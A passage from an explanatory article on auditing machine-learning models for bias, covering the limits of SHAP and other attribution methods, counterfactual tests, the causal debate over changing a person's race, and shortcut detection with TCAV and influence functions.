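The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to make such adjustments, which includes ordinary neural networks. It also requires an input that can take many values, such as savings or age, and a baseline population that includes people outside the range in question. The proof therefore doesn't cover an input with only two values, as sex and race often have in audit data. Such inputs aren't safe either, however. Return to the population in which group and district match for 90% of people, and suppose a model approves applicants with these probabilities:

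| | District 0 | District 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 75% | 20% |
| Group 1 | 20% | 65% |

The average approval chance in this population is 65%, the same as for a person whose group and district both equal 1. For that person, interventional SHAP assigns zero to both features. Yet changing their group from 1 to 0 would cut their chance from 65% to 20%.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so it doesn't imply that every attribution is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For each case they moved one input by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose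 or fell and how much it varied. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted either result about as well as guessing.

The theorem doesn't cover every model and method. If a model is linear, all the methods describe it correctly. The plain gradient reliably detects a response to sufficiently small changes, because it measures exactly that. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. On the tabular data, LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better than guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing, which is discouraging for using attribution maps to find image shortcuts. Bilodeau and colleagues don't prove a result for conditional SHAP, but they expect a similar one.

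Repeated queries do better because they observe the behaviour in question directly. An auditor can keep everything else about the applicant fixed, try $n$ random values of the input within a range of width $\delta$, and conclude that the model relies on the input if the output ever changes. If the model is flat, the output never changes, so specificity is 1. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, and never changes faster than $L$ times the input, the sensitivity is

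$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially when several inputs vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, under similar assumptions, ten inputs need roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. An input with two values needs only one extra query per person, which is the idea behind counterfactual tests.

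### Correlated inputs

Audits for proxies by definition involve correlated inputs, which are especially hard for attribution methods. *Explainability in machine learning*, published in June 2026 by Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino, simulates the problem. (The views are their own, not the Bank's.) They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model (linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other common methods, and compared each ranking with the true weights. They repeated the exercise 500 times.

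With independent features, the top-ten rankings matched the true ones almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten, and a feature with little or no weight often took its place.

The simulation compares explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what each fitted model does. When two features are correlated, a model can rely on the wrong one and still predict well, and a faithful explanation would report that. Low agreement can therefore come from an unfaithful explanation or from a model that learned something other than the true weights. Both are problems for someone who wants to learn what drives defaults in the real world, but only unfaithful explanations are a problem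 for an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can also swap the SHAP rankings of closely correlated inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also give a computer-checked proof that no method can at once rank every pair of correlated inputs, stay true to each model and keep the same order after retraining. If two equally good models use the inputs in opposite orders, a ranking has to change with the model, misdescribe one of them or declare a tie. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable inputs are then reported as tied.

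Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are closely correlated, which is too strong a conclusion for an audit of one deployed model. They acknowledge that SHAP computes each model's scores correctly, and a lender judges applicants with the deployed model, not the average of 25 models. The result does matter for a lender that retrains every month, because a finding that last month's model relied mostly on income may not hold for this month's. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes the related point that different types of model can make the same predictions and still get different SHAP attributions.

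Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated inputs into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score for each group. This suits bias audits because, when postcode, school and surname all carry information about race, the model's combined reliance on them matters more than how the score is divided among them.

### Attributions as bias detectors

Experiments on biased models give more mixed results than the theory does. Papanikou and colleagues trained random forests on American census data to predict high incomes. They compared the gap between men and women in positive predictions with the scores LIME and SHAP gave to sex among people with a positive prediction. They then retrained the models without sex as an input.

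| Data | Outcome gap (points) | Gap after removing sex (points) | LIME score difference | SHAP score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, 2023 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 0.216 | 0.194 |

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that attributions show signs of unfairness where outcome gaps do. This holds here for LIME, whose score differences rank the three datasets in the same order as the gaps. It does not hold for SHAP, which gives sex its smallest score difference in the 1994 data, even though the outcome gap there is larger than in California. But the SHAP differences are larger where removing sex shrank the gap more (by 1.3 points in the 1994 data, 4.4 in California and 12.7 in Louisiana). In the 1994 data, marital status and relationship (which includes values such as "husband") carry much of the same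 information as sex, and their scores rose when sex was removed. A low SHAP score for sex seems to have meant that the model could get much of the same information from other columns, not that it treated men and women alike.

Three datasets are too few to establish this pattern. All three models also had clear outcome gaps, so the experiment can't show how often attributions raise a false alarm on a model without one. It does show that averaging scores without their signs can hide a disparity. When the researchers averaged the LIME scores this way, sex appeared equally important for men and women, but the signed scores showed that it raised men's chances and lowered women's.

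Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran a much larger test on hate-speech detection, using two collections of online comments, five language models and 16 variants of attribution methods. For each comment that mentioned a race, gender or religion, they measured unfairness by swapping the group words (such as "black" for "white") and recording how much the model's confidence in its classification changed. They then checked whether comments with high attribution on the original group words also showed a large change after the swap.

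The table gives the correlations for race in one of the collections. The researchers trained BERT, an older, small model, for this task and instructed Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to do it. Occlusion deletes a word and records how much the output changes. "Size only" means the score doesn't reflect whether a word pushes towards or away from the verdict.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
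| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, size only | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, size only | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, with direction | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods helped identify verdicts that were sensitive to group words. The researchers flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's race-related verdicts with the highest gradient scores. Swapping the group words changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 points among the flagged verdicts and 0.09 points among the rest. Asking Qwen3-4B which verdicts were biased worked badly. The model flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those were less sensitive to the swap than the others.

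General tests of faithfulness did not identify the methods that were best at detecting bias. A common test is to hide the words with the highest scores and measure how far the model's confidence falls. On Qwen3-4B, Integrated Gradients with direction did better on this test than the plain gradient (14.2 against 12.3) but hardly detected bias. A method can rank most words in a comment correctly and still be wrong about the few that name a group.

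Attributions also helped to reduce bias in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training error that grew with the attribution on group words. In one experiment on race with BERT and Integrated Gradients, the difference between groups in false negative rates (the share of hateful comments that the model missed) fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by one point. But the difference in accuracy between the groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version of the model they had chosen to minimise that difference. A penalty of this kind could also train a model to keep relying on group words while giving them low attribution scores. Occlusion and most of the size-only methods still detected bias after such training, but methods based on attention, an internal measure of how much one word draws on another, became much less able to detect it.

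Attributions failed to identify the fairest of several models. The researchers compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four versions of each larger one, ranking them by their average attribution on group words. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the group words in a few hundred comments and measuring the change in the model's output. Swapping ranked the versions of the larger models perfectly, and it usually takes less computing than attribution. Attributions were no better than chance at predicting which version would have the smallest gaps in accuracy or error rates.

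In a small test, six annotators looked at explanations for 48 comments and rated how much each verdict seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated best with measured unfairness when they saw occlusion scores without direction (0.43) or attention scores (0.40). The correlation was 0.12 for the explanations they found easiest to interpret, which were gradient scores without direction. The test compared explanations only with each other, so it doesn't show whether people would have done worse with the comment and the verdict alone.

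The study excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because their attributions fall mainly on the reasoning and not on the comment. Many current models work this way, so the study's results may not apply to them.

### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

Earlier work had raised a different concern, that explanations might be better for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, which is how often the simple model behind an explanation gives the same answer as the model it is meant to imitate. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's fidelity was 21 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. For a network that predicted income, fidelity differed by about 21 points between men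 and women. The gaps were much smaller on hospital and criminal justice data, and the worst-served group was not always the smallest.

An explanation that fits one group badly can make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the apparent gap between groups equals the difference between the groups' average imitation errors. The lender approves 56% of group a and 44% of group b, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the simple model matches the lender's approval rate for group a but approves 5 points too many in group b, it will show a gap of 7 points.

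SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used every input. This follows from completeness, which means that a person's scores plus the average output always add up to the model's actual output, for every group. But completeness is also one of the two conditions in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Scores can have the right total for everyone and still be useless for predicting how the model would respond to a change in one input. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of the inputs, as developers often do to keep explanations short, gaps appeared too.

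Rebalancing the data used to fit the explanations reduced some gaps but not others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) extends the question to text, using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words. It points out that explanations can also be more complex for one gender, and so harder to understand, or more sensitive to small changes in the input.

### When a score is good evidence

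The success of the best methods in the hate-speech study is compatible with the theorem. The researchers measured unfairness by changing the group words and watching the output. Occlusion does almost the same thing by deleting those words, and it is close to the repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. KernelSHAP, which belongs to the family that the theorem covers, did worst of the five methods in the table. Integrated Gradients falls outside that family when direction is ignored, because its scores no longer add up to the output, and its results then improved on both models.

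The version with direction still reached 0.45 on BERT. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible model, and models trained on real data are not the worst case. An auditor may get useful scores from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, but can't know in advance whether the scores will be useful and has to check them against queries on the model being audited.

Scores are also easier to compare within one model than between models. Within a model, comments whose group words score higher are the ones to examine first. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change a model's behavior and therefore its attributions, so a model with a lower average score is not necessarily fairer.

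Interventional SHAP always gives an input a score of exactly zero if the model never uses it. A score for race that differs from zero by more than sampling error therefore proves that the model's output depends on race for at least some combinations of inputs, though perhaps only for combinations that no real applicant has. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores race, because positive and negative effects can cancel, as they did for the person whose approval chance would have dropped from 65% to 20%. With conditional SHAP, even a non-zero score doesn't prove that the model uses an input, since group scored 0.2 in a model that ignored it. An auditor who finds a non-zero interventional score can send the model real applications with only the recorded race changed, and see how many decisions change and for whom.

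## Counterfactual tests: changing one input and comparing decisions

In a counterfactual test, the auditor chooses which input to change, such as the recorded race. A counterfactual explanation instead uses a search procedure, which starts from a single application and finds the most similar one that gets a different decision, for example the same applicant with 3,000 more in income.

### The nearest different decision

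For a model $f$, an applicant $x$ and a measure of distance $d$, the counterfactual explanation is

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns the condition into a penalty, so that ordinary training software can do the search:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

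Here $y'$ is the desired output, and the software raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to it. The paper's suggested distance is the sum of the changes in each input, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which people find easier to follow.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by their income in thousands, adds 5 points for members of group a, and approves scores of 35 or more. An applicant from group b who earns 32,000 is rejected. If the distance measure counts a change of group as large, the counterfactual explanation is "earn 3,000 more", which is true but doesn't mention group. A counterfactual test that switches only the applicant's group to a changes the decision to approval.

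If race changes in an explanation, the decision therefore provably depends on race, but it may still depend on race when the explanation leaves race unchanged. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance test and race. In one set of results, race changed in the explanations for Black students but not in those for white students. Some explanations also set race to values such as 0.3 or −0.4, which don't correspond to any person because the dataset uses only 0 and 1.

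### How many queries an audit needs

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how many fewer queries an auditor can need when given explanations. In their protocol, a company keeps its model secret, and the auditor knows only the model's type. The two first agree on a type of explanation. In each round, the auditor sends an input, and the company returns a decision and an explanation. The auditor then either sends another input or stops and answers yes or no.

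The question is whether the model is sensitive to a chosen input, such as sex. Yadav and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of responsive pairs, meaning pairs of inputs that differ only in sex and get different decisions:

$$s(f) = P\big(f(x) \neq f(x')\big)$$

where $(x, x')$ is a random pair that differs only in the chosen input. A successful auditor answers yes with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever $s(f) > \varepsilon$, and always answers no when $s(f) = 0$. No finite number of queries can guarantee the right answer for sensitivities between zero and $\varepsilon$.

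A property is testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must have the same value of that property. Sensitivity is testable because it depends only on outputs, but label bias is not, because biased and unbiased labels can produce the same model, as in the hospital example.

An auditor without explanations can send random pairs. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs is responsive, the chance that $n$ random pairs include none is

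$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

so $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs are enough. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this comes to about 300 pairs. Each pair takes two queries, or one if the auditor already has the model's decisions on real applicants. This works for every type of model.

For a linear classifier, which approves when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a cutoff, a single counterfactual explanation is enough to show the inputs' relative weights. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. Suppose a lender approves when 3 × income + 4 × savings reaches 25, and an applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 1. The sum is 13, and the nearest approved applicant has an income of 4.44 and savings of 2.92. The changes, 1.44 and 1.92, are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the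 weights. The applicant's district doesn't change, so its weight must be zero.

This result holds only for straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the changes, the nearest approved applicant has 3 more in savings and the same income, even though the model uses income. Explanations that change few inputs are easier for applicants to use but give an auditor less information. The result also requires the company to return fractional values for inputs such as sex. Because any nonzero weight produces a "yes", the weight may be so small that it changes hardly any decisions.

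Anchor explanations can be much less useful. An anchor is a region around the applicant in which the decision stays the same, such as "refused as long as income is below 30 and savings are below 5". In the worst case, the region contains only applicants whose decisions the auditor could already infer. The number of queries then grows with the number of inputs, as it does for an auditor who learns the whole model without explanations. Typical anchors helped more, cutting the number of queries needed to estimate the model's weights by more than half on American census data.

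For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of conditions that leads to each decision. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but on average far fewer queries were enough to find a tree's use of sex:

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, depth 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
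| Credit default, depth 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The auditor in this experiment answers yes as soon as sex appears in a path through the decision tree. But a tree can split on sex and reach the same decision on both sides, so a careful auditor would also look for two cases that differ only in sex and receive different decisions.

### Beyond linear models and trees

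If the auditor can list every model the company might be using, each answer rules some of them out, and the auditor can stop when all the remaining models lead to the same verdict. Nobody can write such a list for a large neural network. A neural network's boundary between approval and refusal is also usually curved, so one counterfactual explanation shows which inputs matter near one applicant but may be a poor guide elsewhere.

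Finding the nearest counterfactual can also be hard. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, report fast exact methods for single linear classifiers and decision trees. For common neural networks and tree ensembles the problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case probably doesn't exist. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a roughly nearest counterfactual for these models when inputs are yes-or-no. These are worst-case results, and Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, efficiently computed counterfactuals with formal guarantees on benchmark tree ensembles and neural networks.

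A counterfactual explanation can cover a set of applications at once. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings, and an applicant has only a job. Adding a guarantor ensures approval whatever else changes, while adding savings ensures it only if the applicant keeps the job. This could help in a bias audit, because if a change ensures approval only when race stays the same, some pair of applicants who differ only in race must get different decisions.

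Explanations save an auditor work only if the company answers truthfully, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that checking a company's explanations can take a prohibitively large number of queries.

### When other inputs would change too

Switching a protected attribute cannot reveal bias if the model never receives that attribute. In the district model described earlier, switching an applicant's group never changes the decision, even though outcomes differ widely between groups. The auditor has to switch a proxy instead, such as the district or the name on a CV.

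A partial dependence plot extends the switch to a whole range of values. The auditor sets input $j$ to the value $v$ for everyone, leaves their other inputs $x_{i,-j}$ alone and averages the outputs:

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

Repeating this for many values of $v$ gives a curve. A related plot, called individual conditional expectation, draws a separate line for each person.

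In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) use a simulated job market of 2,000 people to show how such plots can mislead. Age and gender affect experience, and experience affects the chance of an interview. A model that receives only experience has no plot for gender. If the model also receives age and gender, it has one, but the plot holds experience fixed, so it leaves out any disadvantage that one gender faced in gaining experience.

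Averaging can also hide effects. In the simulation, the chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls for the other. If the two effects were equally strong and the groups equally large, the plot for age would be flat, though the individual lines would show both trends. A plot based on applicants also describes a different population from job seekers as a whole, because only 23% of one gender applied, compared with 63% of the other.

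An auditor can read a plot as the effect of changing an input in the real world only if the inputs held fixed satisfy the backdoor criterion. They must account for everything that influences both the varied input and the outcome, and must not include anything that the varied input influences. Holding experience fixed violates this condition for both age and gender, because both influence it. For example, changing a 50-year-old's age to 22 while leaving 25 years of experience on the CV creates an applicant who could not exist.

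If changing one input changes the model's output, the model relies on that input. Hansen and Loftus question whether black-box auditors should use any method of this kind, but that goes too far when the auditor only wants to test for such reliance. People misread the plots when they treat them as forecasts of how real people would fare if they were older or of another gender.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offer a definition that includes the knock-on changes. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that depends on group changed accordingly:

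$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

$U$ stands for background facts about the person that group membership does not affect. The calculation infers $U$ from the person's record, changes the group from $a$ to $a'$, and then recomputes everything that depends on group.

In the main example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is $X = U + A$, where $U$ is aggressiveness and $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others. A driver in the group with $X = 3$ must have $U = 2$, and would have had $X = 2$ outside the group. A premium equal to $X$ is unfair because it would fall from 3 to 2, while a premium equal to $X - A$ is fair because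 it would be 2 in both cases.

Switching only the recorded race gives the opposite results. The premium based on $X$ passes because it doesn't use race. The premium based on $X - A$ fails because it rises from 2 to 3 when the auditor changes $A$ from 1 to 0 and keeps $X$ fixed. The test correctly shows that this premium uses race, but an auditor who treats all use of race as unfair would reject the better model.

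To apply the definition, an auditor needs a causal model, and the data often can't show which model is right. Two auditors with different assumptions about why people buy red cars can reach different verdicts on the same premium. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

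Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to simpler measures. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies it has equal approval rates, and that any algorithm with equal approval rates can be trivially modified to satisfy it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The modification matters to an auditor because a model without it can have equal approval rates and still fail the definition. Suppose half of each group has a degree, group has no effect on education, and a model approves graduates in group A and non-graduates in group B. Approval rates are equal, but every decision would change with the applicant's group.

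### What it means to change a person's race

In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, the US Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). Social scientists test employers in a similar way. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to CVs, and the CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

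Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that counterfactual tests of discrimination rest on a misunderstanding of race. An experimenter can easily change a name or a photograph, but if race is a social construct, as most academics in the debate accept, no one could change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same. Slavery, segregation and unequal access to work and schooling created racial categories, and those categories affect what other facts about a person mean. In an example from Mossé and colleagues, a CV lists Howard University, a historically Black institution. That line means something different under a white-sounding name, so changing the name changes more than one thing about the CV. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling an act discriminatory requires an account of what race is and a moral theory of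 what is fair.

*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) applies the objection to the kind of causal diagram used in counterfactual fairness. An arrow from sex to choice of university department represents sex as distinct from the choice and as a cause of it. The paper compares this with religion, where beliefs and practices are part of being religious rather than effects of it. If the same holds for sex, changing the arrow also changes what "sex" means in the diagram.

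Defenders of the causal approach are more specific about what the experimenter changes. Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed that it is the employer's perception of race, while Sen and Wasow (2016) proposed that it is one component of the bundle that makes up race. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) finds both proposals too complicated for the CV experiment, in which the name is simply a signal of race. On this view, a difference in callbacks is evidence of racial discrimination if the names signal different races and no other difference between applicants. Weinberger accepts that sociological and moral questions help determine what counts as a signal of race. The choice of definition can affect court cases because researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with unlawful disparate treatment, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024)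 point out.

Mossé and colleagues propose treating race as a higher-level description of many lower-level facts, much as "red" describes both crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can make a thing red without giving it a particular shade. Similarly, researchers can study the effect of race by changing some of the facts that constitute it, provided they state which ones. Others can then challenge that choice on factual or moral grounds.

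Part of this dispute doesn't arise when the test is run on a model, because an auditor can change the race column and nothing else. If the decision changes, the model relies on that column, regardless of what race is. The auditor still has to decide which other inputs to change along with the race column, and whether the difference in decisions amounts to discrimination.

### Auditing hiring decisions one at a time

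A method for hiring audits published in August 2026 leaves the choice of inputs to its user. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), the user sorts the inputs into qualifications and a set $P$ of protected attributes and their close proxies. Software then sets every input in $P$ to the value of an advantaged group, leaves the qualifications alone and scores the candidate again. The shift is

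$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0})$$

where $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x_{P \to 0})$ the new one. The software flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Barach's two experiments show how much the sorting depends on judgement. Being over 40 counts as a protected attribute in the census data, while age counts as a qualification in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. The set $P$ contained only sex, race and age in the census experiment and only race in the COMPAS experiment, so neither shows how well the method handles proxies such as postcode.

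For the census experiment, Barach trained a simple model to predict high incomes, as a stand-in for a hiring system. Rescoring people changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Barach then compared several ways of ranking decisions by how likely they were to have changed. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random changed decision above a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

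| Ranking by | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cutoff | 0.883 |
| Group membership | 0.672 |
| Protected inputs' share of total attribution | 0.265 |

The attribution share did worse than guessing because it ignores the cutoff. Sex may account for most of a candidate's attribution, but if the candidate is far below the cutoff, switching sex won't change the decision. But this is a crude use of attribution. Barach's own formula shows that in a linear model, the attributions of the protected inputs add up to $\Delta(x)$ if they keep their signs and use the same baseline.

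The 0.963 is also less impressive than it looks, because the second score determines both the shift and whether the decision changed. An auditor who has scored everyone twice already knows which decisions changed and doesn't need to rank them by shift. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the harmed candidates, those whose refusal became an acceptance. Reviewing only the decisions that changed, which make up 0.90% of the total, would find all of them.

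The other 7.1% of decisions changed from acceptance to refusal, which is strange if the second score treats everyone as a member of the advantaged group. Age may explain this, because the method classes people over 40 as disadvantaged even though earnings generally rise with age.

The software also lists reasons for each shift, taken from a linear approximation of the model. One candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The listed reasons were sex (9.83 points), age (7.16) and race (4.52), which together account for 21.5 of the 38 points. The test correctly showed that the protected inputs had changed the decision, but its explanation was incomplete.

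Reversing every flagged decision in the census data raised women's selection rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to qualifications correlated with sex, such as education and weekly working hours. If the user had put working hours in $P$ instead, the software could have flagged different decisions.

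## Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

A counterfactual test covers only the inputs that an auditor thinks of changing. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

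Much of the network's good result came from telling the institutions apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the same test. That rule can't rank patients within one institution, where the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). A separate network, trained to identify an image's source, was right for 99.95% of NIH images.

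The team then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the internal rise is clear.

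Heat maps of the network that identified each image's source highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to mark left and right. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in every test image. The researchers noticed only by looking through the images themselves that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

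### Testing a concept that the auditor names

X-rays and photographs consist of pixels, so they have no "metal token" or "woman" column for an auditor to change. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in which the auditor defines a concept by collecting examples of it.

The auditor runs these examples and a set of random images through the network. At a chosen layer $l$, the network turns each image $x$ into a list of activations, $f_l(x)$. A linear classifier learns to separate the concept's activations from the random ones, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$. The auditor then calculates how the network's score for a class $k$, written $h_{l,k}$, responds to a small step in that direction:

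$$S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the images in class $k$, the set $X_k$, for which the response is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has two activations and $v = (0.6,\, 0.8)$. An image with gradient $(2, -1)$ has a response of $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and an image with gradient $(1, -1)$ has a response of $-0.2$. If 80 of 100 images have positive responses, the score is 0.8. Because the score counts only signs, a tiny response counts as much as a large one. A high score therefore shows that the concept consistently pushes the model towards the class, but the effect may be too small to change any decisions.

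Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and discard a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers, neither of which had classes for gender or race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". They write that such results "confirmed our suspicion", and the phrase is accurate because TCAV tests only the concepts an auditor has listed.

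Testing a preset list of concepts can still produce surprises. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for mild cases, although doctors associate it with more serious disease. The model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The researchers could find the unexpected association only because they had included that aneurysm among the clinical signs to test.

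Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were more reliable in some training sets than in others. Performance on pictures without captions showed how much each network had used the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely followed that performance.

The example pictures can be biased themselves. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. If an auditor's pictures of women are mostly set in kitchens, the vector for "female" may partly represent kitchens, and a high score for "apron" would then be poor evidence that the model relies on gender.

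### Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Influence functions don't need a named concept. They rank training examples by their effect on a particular prediction, and so could give an auditor a path from a bad decision back to the records responsible. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive to do for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics that requires no retraining:

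$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test case, $\hat\theta$ are the model's weights and $L$ is the error on one case. The gradient on the right describes how training on $z$ would shift the weights, and the one on the left describes how a shift in the weights changes the error on the test case. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, describes how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. Removing $z$ from the $n$ training examples changes the error on the test case by approximately $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

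Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which it predicts for everybody, and is trained on ten cases, three defaults (1) and seven repayments (0). If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, training sets $\theta$ to the average outcome, 0.3, and $H$ is 1. The left-hand gradient is 0.3 for a test applicant who repays, and the right-hand gradient is −0.7 for a training case that defaulted. The influence is 0.21, so removing one default should lower the test error by 0.021. Retraining on the other nine cases lowers it by 0.020.

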